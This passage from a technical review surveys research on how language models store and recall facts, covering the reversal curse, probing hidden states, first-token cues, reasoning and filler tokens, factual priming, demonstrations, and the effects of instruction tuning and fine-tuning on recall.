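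The difference in recall was larger than the difference in storage in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, which had not stored many of the rare facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the number of readers is only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, and they expect a more direct measure to show a stronger pattern.

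### The reversal curse

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues documented the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to complete "B is". In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can recall that the band Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club but cannot recall which famous band first played there.

A likely reason is that models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on a sentence that names Oasis before the Boardwalk makes "the Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis", but does not directly make "Oasis" more probable after "the Boardwalk". In the three-step account of recall, information about a subject gathers at the subject's last token. The subject of the reverse question is the club, so the information at the last token of its name has to include Oasis. Text that states the fact in the other order could teach the model this association, but such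 text may be rare.

In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer stored facts through reverse questions than through direct ones. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of its stored facts, compared with 82.9% for the direct questions. The storage prompts always test recall of the object, which might favour direct questions, but the difference remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts that had failed the storage test, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

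In multiple-choice form, with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally difficult for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but cannot always recall it in reverse.

Models could answer the multiple-choice questions with an association in only one direction, though. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed, and its options include Love and Money. A model can go from each band's name to its bassist, as the article does, and choose the band that matches. The result is good evidence that the models store the fact, but perhaps in a form they can use directly in only one direction.

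### Ranking answers from hidden states

Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge by how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Let Ω be all the pairs that combine a right answer *a* with a wrong answer *b* to the same question, and let *S* be the score that the method assigns to an answer. The measure is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of pairs in Ω)

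*K* is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and averages 0.5 if the scores are random. The same model can rank answers differently depending on how they are scored. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's output, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

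Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. These relations usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the model generated one answer by greedy decoding and another 1,000 by sampling at temperature 1. A second model marked each answer right or wrong. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions on average, and in those cases they added it to the candidates.

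Two of the three external scores were the answer probability and its length-adjusted version. The third was the probability that the model would say yes when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a probe that used the model's hidden state after the question and answer to estimate whether the answer was right.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidates were:

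| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The answer probability ranks three pairs correctly, so *K* is 3/8. The model's judgement of the proposed answers ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight. "Volvo Buses", one of the right answers, did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples. The probe gives it a probability of less than one half of being right, so a perfect ranking does not mean that the model represents the answer as certain.

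### Answers that a model never gives

The probe had a higher average *K* than the best external score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, would be a relative gap of 40%, so the figure does not mean that 40% of the facts were hidden.

The model's judgement of a proposed answer was always the best external score. All three models could therefore recognise right answers better than how likely they were to produce them would suggest, much like the models in WikiProfile that did better on multiple-choice questions.

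In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required a perfect ranking, no right answer in any wording among the samples, and a probability below 0.01 for the reference answer. On average, 7.2% of the questions passed. The model may still generate the missing answers very rarely, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

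Generating more answers and choosing the best one can therefore recover only some of the hidden facts. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when Gekhman and colleagues also added the reference answer to the samples wherever it was missing. A user could not do this, because it requires knowing the right answer.

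### What a probe may have learned

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its success may come partly from what it learned in training rather than from facts stored in the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear classifier, which adds up weighted values from a single hidden state, and kept the test facts out of its training data. The classifier therefore could not have memorised test facts such as who makes the Volvo B58.

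The probe could, however, have learned general features of right answers to these four kinds of question. Both right answers in the Volvo example repeat a word from the question, and a hidden state could represent that repetition even if the model had stored no facts about buses. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions like those in the test, whereas the external scores had no such training. Part of the 40% gap may therefore come from this training. A probe trained only on surface features of the questions and answers would help to measure how much.

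A probe could also learn to recognise questions the model can answer, if the right answers in its training data came from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a higher temperature.

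This choice also makes it less likely that the probe merely learned to favour high-probability answers. Such a probe would do well in training, where the right answers were those the model gave by greedy decoding, but it would rank a reference answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom. The 9% result therefore suggests that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the answer probabilities do not reflect. The size of the gap is less certain, and the study covers only four relations, one wording per question and models with at most 9 billion parameters.

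### Looking for the answer among likely tokens

The model's ranking of possible next tokens also contains information about answers it does not give. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure Hits@k, the share of questions for which a token from the right answer is among the *k* most likely tokens. On questions from the DBpedia database, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% for the top token and 57.9% for the top five.

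This measure is too loose to establish that a fact is stored. A token counts as a match if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the answer, so "and" would match "Portland". The chance of an accidental match increases with *k*.

Tao and colleagues also let the model answer "unsure", which sometimes hid a right answer. When they filtered out tokens related to "unsure", Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. A prompt that encourages caution can therefore lower recall scores even when the model could give the right answer, although some of the additional right answers may be lucky guesses.

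### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues placed the first token of the reference answer at the start of the model's reply and had the model generate the rest by greedy decoding. For example, if a model wrongly names Vienna as Marta Wellin's birthplace, they might supply "Tri" and see whether it completes "Trieste". Their paper's title refers to the similar experience of people who can recall a word after hearing its first sound.

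The experiments covered 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The closed-book questions came from three English datasets. The main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the first token would reveal the whole answer.

The share of errors that the first token corrected ranged from 21.6% in the smallest Gemma model to 48.6% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In 13 of the models, including the largest, it was 40–50%. The first token also made some right answers wrong, about 390 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 1,430 answers it corrected.

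Every prompt, with or without the added token, contained the same five demonstrations. They showed the model how to give a short answer, and each question was worded so that the relation was clear, so an unclear format or relation probably explains few of the remaining errors. Because the demonstrations never varied, the experiment does not measure how many other errors they prevented.

Giving a model the first token of the correct answer helped most when the model had already ranked that token highly. Averaged over the 16 models, it corrected 65.5% of errors where the token had ranked second to fifth, compared with 30.3% where it had ranked below 1,000th. For Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the errors that could be corrected by giving the beginning of the answer needed only the first token.

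### Right and wrong starts

Correcting an error after seeing the first token of the answer does not prove that the model had stored the fact, because the token could help it guess. A person who does not know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after learning that the name begins with P. Sok and colleagues therefore describe the corrected errors as recoverable with a cue, and use further tests to check whether they were recall failures.

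The improvement from supplying the correct first token did not come simply from starting the reply for the model. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and a neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point. A more demanding comparison supplied the most likely token that did not begin the reference answer. On TriviaQA questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had such an alternative, accuracy was 66.3% without a supplied token, 86.1% with the correct one and 51.7% with the plausible wrong one.

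These results show that the content of the token matters, but a model that was only guessing would also do better with the right first letter. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the model's confidence after right and wrong starts. They paired questions from the same dataset that had the same type of answer, such as a place, and swapped the first tokens of the answers, so that each token was the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other. A question about an Olympic host city might receive "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in another.

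The test used only questions whose correct first token was outside the model's most likely candidates. It compared the correct token with an incorrect one to which the model had given a similar probability. If the token merely narrowed the possible answers, the model should be equally confident after either one, and the correct token would lead to higher confidence about 50% of the time. It did so in 60.0% of cases for Gemma 3 12B, 64.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, 65.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 66.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

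This is evidence that the models had stored some of the answers, but the effect is moderate. A model would need to have stored only a fifth to a third of these facts to produce the observed percentages, if it were always more confident after the right start for stored facts and equally likely to favor either start for the rest. Partial knowledge could also contribute, since a model that has stored only that an author is Japanese may be more confident after the beginning of a Japanese name. Most of the effect remained in Llama 3.1 8B when the answer types were narrower, but narrower types cannot remove every such clue.

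Sampled reasoning tends to recover the same facts as the first token. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 reasoned attempts succeeded on 77% of the errors that the first token corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. However, 16 attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly.

The first-token results show that many errors are decided at the start of the answer. Supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of errors, but not all of these were necessarily recall failures, because the model may have completed some answers it had not stored.

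Finding the right start without knowing the answer is also difficult. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try a start for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, then choose the resulting answer with the highest probability. Exact-match accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, although the candidates included a right answer for 64.2% of the questions. The model was usually more confident after the right start than after an arbitrary one, but it often remained most confident in its original wrong start.

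### Why phrasing mattered in some models but not others

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in WikiProfile. They compared questions close to the article's wording with conversational versions in 104 tests covering all 13 models, with and without reasoning. By contrast, Jang and colleagues' small fine-tuned models could recall nearly every new capital from a plain statement but none from a list entry.

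The two studies varied phrasing to very different degrees. In WikiProfile, both versions were complete questions, such as "What is the name of the bassist...?" and "Who was the bassist...?". Jang and colleagues compared a sentence to complete with an entry ending in a colon, and found that the last few tokens before the answer mattered most. A chatbot's usual format puts the same markers between any question and the reply, so two wordings of a question may lead to similar hidden states where the answer begins. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

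The models also had different training. A widely used model has probably been trained on many facts in several wordings and to answer many kinds of question. The fine-tuned models that failed on list entries were trained only on statements in both stages of their fine-tuning.

Larger models can also depend on the format in which they learned a fact. In an experiment from *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned new facts through brief additional training. It scored 0.78 on reworded questions when both training and test used a plain question-and-answer layout, but only 0.30 when the test used the model's chat format. With the fact in the prompt, it scored 0.80. Changing the layout lowered the score much more than rewording the question did.

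Repetitive training does not always have this effect. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained repeatedly on the same sentence for each fact, in two formats. They still answered paraphrased questions accurately, but did worse when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on varied questions and paraphrases improved their performance on these harder tasks, even without examples of how to apply the fact.

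Phrasing may still have changed some answers in WikiProfile, even though the tests found no significant effect. They compared overall success rates, which can be equal even if a model recalls different facts with each wording. They also used a strict correction for the large number of comparisons. At a success rate of about 80%, a difference of 4 percentage points in one comparison would probably not have counted as significant, assuming the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent. The result rules out large average differences between two ordinary ways of asking a question, but not failures on individual facts or with unfamiliar forms of request.

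## Reasoning before the answer as an aid to recall

Many deployed models write out reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends on both the question and that reasoning, so the model supplies part of its own prompt. In a mathematics problem, this lets the model work through the steps one at a time. Reasoning also helps a model recall a birthplace, although that involves no such steps.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared normal reasoning with a prompt that forced the model to leave its reasoning empty. A second model extracted the final answer from each response, and the answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. These are the scores without and with reasoning:

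| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% |

Part of the difference may come from the empty reasoning, which is unfamiliar to models that normally reason. Still, the two larger models gained from reasoning, whereas two years earlier *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) concluded that written-out reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks.

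### Why extra text could help

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can do little computation to find the fact. Each token of reasoning adds a position at which the model can compute, and later positions can use the result. The written tokens also re-enter the network at the first layer. If the model retrieves a related fact in its upper layers and writes it out, the early layers can then use it.

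Reasoning also lets the model repeat the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden state at "Beats Music" cannot depend on the words that follow it. If the model writes the name again in its reasoning, the new mention comes after the whole question, so the information gathered there can depend on the question. This follows from how transformers process text, but no one has yet shown that it explains the gains.

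### Which recall failures reasoning corrects

Calderon and colleagues ran the WikiProfile questions both with and without reasoning. Seven of their 13 models had training in reasoning. For the GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 models, they used a prompt that asked for it. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all facts tested, and the last is the share of recall failures that reasoning corrected:

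| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but never recalled | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |

Reasoning before answering let models trained to reason recall 40–65% of the stored facts that they had not recalled directly. GPT-5 still failed to recall about 12% of all the facts despite having stored them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 11%.

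Reasoning recovered a much smaller share of the facts that had failed the storage test. Calderon and colleagues give this share as 5–20% in their text and 5–15% in a caption. Their results for individual models range from about 4% to 19%, so the wider range is the right one. The shares for the strongest models are based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had about 40 that failed the test, and reasoning recovered about six of them.

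They conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. If it mostly let models work out answers from other facts, it should also have helped them answer many questions about facts they had not stored. They acknowledge that this argument is incomplete, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Another reason for caution is that a fact counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four questions about it, and in the larger models 40–50% of the facts that failed did so only on the reverse questions. A stored fact may therefore need a smaller improvement to pass than one that is not stored. The figures also leave out facts that passed without reasoning but failed with it.

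### Rare facts and reverse questions

Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, narrowing the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing that gap from 9 points to 2.

However, the models had more failures to correct on rare facts and reverse questions. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 36.7% of the rare facts it stored and 15.4% of the popular ones. Reasoning improved recall by more percentage points on rare facts but corrected a smaller share of the failures, about 55% compared with 73% for popular facts. For GPT-5, reasoning corrected similar shares of failures on reverse and direct questions, about 73% and 70%.

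Reasoning reduced the popularity gap in eight of the 13 models and the gap between direct and reverse questions in nine. The Gemma models were among the exceptions in both cases.

### Why more varied answers do not explain the gain

Reasoning might help simply by making a model's answers more varied. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts might give the right answer twice if it reasons differently each time. It would then seem able to recall the fact, although most of its answers would still be wrong.

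Calderon and colleagues point out that more variety can make at least one correct answer more likely, but cannot make a model answer correctly nearly every time. They therefore measured how many questions each model answered correctly at different levels of consistency. If a model gave *k* correct answers out of *n*, they estimated the probability of at least *m* correct answers in a new set of *n*:

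P(at least m correct) = Σ C(n, j) × (k/n)ʲ × (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to n

A question passed at a given level if this probability was above 0.5. For example, a model that answers correctly seven times out of eight has a 74% chance of getting at least seven again, so the question passes at that level. With six correct answers, its chance of getting at least seven is 37%, so the question fails.

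With reasoning, the models trained to reason answered more questions correctly at both low and high levels of consistency, which more varied answers cannot explain. In the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, prompted reasoning made at least one correct answer more likely but reduced the number of questions they answered consistently, so more varied answers may explain much of the effect. GPT-4.1 improved slightly on both measures. Training in reasoning could account for the difference between the models, but they also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

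### Extra computation without content

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the reasoning matters or only the extra computation. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers.

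The main measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With 100 samples per question, reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets. More varied answers alone could raise this measure, but accuracy on a single answer also improved. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit detectably more than simple ones, although only about 100 questions had that label.

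Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The model produced its final answer after this filler:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The figures are accuracy on a single answer. The figures for normal reasoning leave out 25 and 39 questions, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but the filler clearly provided more than half of the gain.

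Some of that gain may come from switching reasoning on, since the model may have had more training in this mode. To check, Gekhman and colleagues compared the long filler with a single "Let me think." The long filler gave consistently better results, so the additional computation helped too. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with filler length up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning, but gave the correct year, 2018, after either normal reasoning or the long filler. In its normal reasoning, the model had only restated the question and planned a search it could not carry out.

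### Factual priming

The filler never matched normal reasoning on pass@k, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. When Gekhman and colleagues read the reasoning, they found few logical steps but many facts related to the question. They proposed that stating such facts makes the answer easier for the model to recall, an effect they called factual priming.

To test the idea, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that only restated the question, along with statements that gave either the correct answer or the model's own answer as the solution. They then gave the model the remaining facts, either as context in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning with reasoning on. For comparison, they used filler of the same length.

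Both versions clearly outperformed their fillers. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the facts worked as well as the full reasoning and used much less text.

A fact could still mention the answer without presenting it as the solution, so in a stricter version with reasoning off, Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above that of the filler. The remaining facts could still help a model infer the answer or rule out alternatives, so the experiment does not fully separate easier retrieval from better guessing.

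The main example asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning off again, the model still answered correctly when given the facts from its reasoning without the statement about the tenth king, but it named the seventh king when given filler instead. The list may have primed the name, but it also gave the model each king's position, which a question about a birthplace does not require.

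### When the related facts are wrong

A model can also state false facts in its reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in 100 pieces of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

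Hard questions may lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy after false facts against its accuracy after true ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, while a slope of 1 would suggest that false facts had no effect. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison seems to offer. Some of the accuracies came from as few as ten attempts, and the random error in such small samples flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference.

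The comparison also cannot show that the false facts caused the wrong answers. The model may produce both when it retrieves little about the subject. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical reasoning would test directly whether they cause wrong answers.

Choosing only attempts whose facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts requires a web search, and a user who can search could look up the answer. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward reasoning that contains true facts.

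### Priming compared with demonstrations

Suppose a model names Vienna instead of Trieste as the birthplace of the fictional composer Marta Wellin. Demonstrations about Mozart and Brahms show that the answer should be a city of birth. A priming fact would more likely be about Wellin, such as that her father was a shipwright. It adds information that may be associated with Trieste in the model's weights, though it does not clarify the request.

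The facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash even when they were supplied as ordinary context with reasoning turned off, so a user could in principle provide them. But it would be hard for the user to know which facts to choose, because in the experiment they came from the model's own attempt to answer the question.

Demonstrations can also prime the model if they are similar enough to the question. The list of Nepal's other kings, for example, resembles a set of demonstrations for a single relation. Priming may partly explain why GPT-3 scored much higher with 64 similar demonstrations than with 64 random ones, although some of the similar ones also contained the answer.

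A user can check demonstrations before adding them to the prompt, but usually nobody checks the facts in a model's reasoning. Reasoning also does not reliably protect a model from falsehoods in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, follows the prompt when the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

### Longer reasoning

Switching reasoning on usually helps recall, but making it longer often does not. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. The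 lowest limits had often cut their reasoning short.

Longer reasoning also made some models more willing to answer. Most of the prompts allowed "I don't know", and on SimpleQA the share of questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew longer. At the lower reasoning setting, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. In one case, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong.

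Zhao, Hooi and Ng argue that reasoning cannot add to the information a model already contains about an arbitrary fact. Reasoning could still help the model recall a stored fact, because a model may contain the information even when its first answer is wrong.

Training can make reasoning more useful without making it much longer. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Its average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. The trained model often produced the right answer earlier instead of recalling more related facts first.

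### Demonstrations for models that reason: factual questions

A reasoning model has less to gain from demonstrations. It has usually been trained to follow instructions about format, and an ordinary factual question already states the relation. The only other benefit demonstrations might offer is better retrieval, which reasoning can also provide.

The closest evidence comes from medical exams. *From Medprompt to o1* tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with five demonstrations in the prompt. The model scored clearly lower on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, than it did without them, based on three runs of each prompt. Across several medical tests, the effect of demonstrations was inconsistent but negative on average. These tests are multiple-choice, and many questions describe a patient's case, so they test reasoning as well as recall. The result may not apply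 to open questions about single facts.

Demonstrations led GPT-5.2 to use remembered laws less often on science problems, but those problems also combine recall with calculation. Neither result shows whether three true demonstrations would make a reasoning model recall a birthplace more or less reliably.

### Demonstrations for models that reason: mathematics and other tasks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) advises against giving the model any demonstrations, stating that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. The passage gives no figures and does not distinguish factual questions from mathematics or code.

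"Consistently" is too strong as a general description. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% with no demonstrations to 91.29% with 30. The boundary between four and five stars is partly a matter of convention, and demonstrations can show where it lies.

The advice suits mathematics and logic better. On reasoning puzzles set in altered versions of the real world, *Absurd World* (2026) found that a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% zero-shot but 88–98% with demonstrations, depending on the rules. Scores fell much further for some models without built-in reasoning, so the problem is not specific to reasoning models.

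Wang, Liang and colleagues, who found large losses on the AIME mathematics test, also examined how the demonstrations misled the models. One problem was about the digits 1 to 8 and divisibility by 22. A model copied a step from a similar-looking demonstration, but that step was meant to make the difference between two numbers small and did not apply to the new problem.

Results improved when the model compared the demonstration's problem with the new one, noted which methods carried over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the demonstration's solution. With a further round of revision, this raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 12.0 points over zero-shot. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that the model did not use well when they were only placed before the question.

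Demonstrations can also affect how much a model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that longer worked solutions in the demonstrations generally improved base models' scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On harder problems, demonstrations could limit the length of the reasoning, so the model's developers used zero-shot prompts for those.

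If short factual demonstrations restrict reasoning in the same way, they could reduce its benefit for recall. Asking the same factual questions with and without demonstrations, and with reasoning on and off, would show whether this happens.

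## Facts that further training makes harder to recall

After pretraining, developers tune most deployed models to follow instructions, and sometimes train them further on a specialist subject. This training could erase facts stored in the weights, or leave the facts in place but make the model less likely to state them. If demonstrations in the prompt about other subjects bring back many answers that are hard to guess, the model must still have those facts stored. If they don't, the facts may be gone or just harder to recall.

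### Base models and their tuned versions

FACT-BENCH compares eleven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Given the same ten demonstrations, ten of the base models scored 1.8 to 11.9 points higher on the Contains metric than their tuned versions, and the eleventh pair practically tied. Yuan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms recall. Mistral-7B lost the most, falling from 42.60% to 30.75%, while LLaMA-33B lost about 3 points.

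The zero-shot results are less consistent. The tuned Falcon-40B scored 40.25% on the Contains metric and the base model scored 30.90%, but with ten demonstrations the base model led by about 2 points. Without demonstrations, the base model probably often failed to treat the prompt as a request for an answer.

Wu, Khan and colleagues compared 35 base and 14 tuned models using lists of 50 bare pairs and 100 answer options. Accuracy was lower after tuning in 12 of the 13 models for which they give both scores. It fell from 0.749 to 0.511 in Gemma 7B and from 0.846 to 0.739 in Llama 2 70B, which left the tuned 70-billion-parameter model level with the 7-billion-parameter base model. Only a tuned version of Mixtral improved, from 0.832 to 0.835. Two tuned versions of Mistral-7B scored 0.639 and 0.750, so the loss depends on how developers tune a model.

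A bare list of names and dates looks more like pretraining text than a chat, so this format may put tuned models at a disadvantage. All of these models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Newer pairs of models

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, addressed the problem of layout by testing tuned models in both chat format and plain text. They asked for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5% of the true figure. For each wording, they sampled 8–12 answers and took the most common one. The table gives each model's accuracy with its best wording:

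| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, chat | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% |

The chat format therefore does not explain the large losses in Gemma 3. With only 100 questions, the differences of 5–8 points in the other two models could be due to chance.

The base Gemma 3 27B gave the right answer in at least one sample for 95% of the places, compared with 69% for the tuned model in chat. About a dozen samples can show only that the right answers became rare, though Khalil and Mourad take the drop as a sign that the tuned model forgot facts. In *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked some right answers first even though the model had not produced them in 1,000 samples.

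They also ran a complete question-answering system on six relations, changing only the weights. The main prompts contained 4 to 12 demonstrations. Tuning lowered the overall score (maximum 1) by 0.085 in both Gemma 3 models, by 0.016 in Mistral Nemo and not at all in Gemma 2, so demonstrations did not make up for the loss in Gemma 3. The score also rewards a model for leaving an answer blank when none exists, so it does not measure recall alone.

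The effect of further training on recall depends on the kind of training and the task. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models recalled structured knowledge better than their base counterparts.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Training on a specialist subject can also lower scores on general questions. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions whose answers gave the correct option and an explanation. The model's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, but its accuracy on the non-medical subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose slightly.

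The same facts were tested in both forms to rule out a difference between the two sets of questions. Exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the right answer also remained the model's top choice almost as often as before. Many answers must therefore have started correctly and gone wrong later, for example by running on into an explanation.

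Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but not after it. For 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the model again answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly.

The demonstrations corrected 270 of the 300 answers, but only 232 of the 300 had problems of length or format. They must also have corrected at least 38 of the other 68, which included wrong names, refusals and correct answers that exact match had rejected. Most of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the model answered, and some of the rest was probably recall failure.

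### Training on facts the model does not know

Developers sometimes use further training to add new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects facts the model already knows in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They trained Google's PaLM 2-S base model on questions about 12 relations, such as where a place is located. They kept the number of training questions constant and varied the share that were unknown, meaning the model had never answered them correctly in repeated few-shot tests. None of the test questions appeared in the training data, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew.

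The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5–10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything, the unknown facts had clearly lowered its test accuracy.

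Accuracy fell most when all the training facts were unknown to the model. In that case, overall test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on facts that the model had reliably known before training fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. When all the training facts were reliably known, accuracy on reliably known test facts stayed above 98%.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to results from many stages of training:

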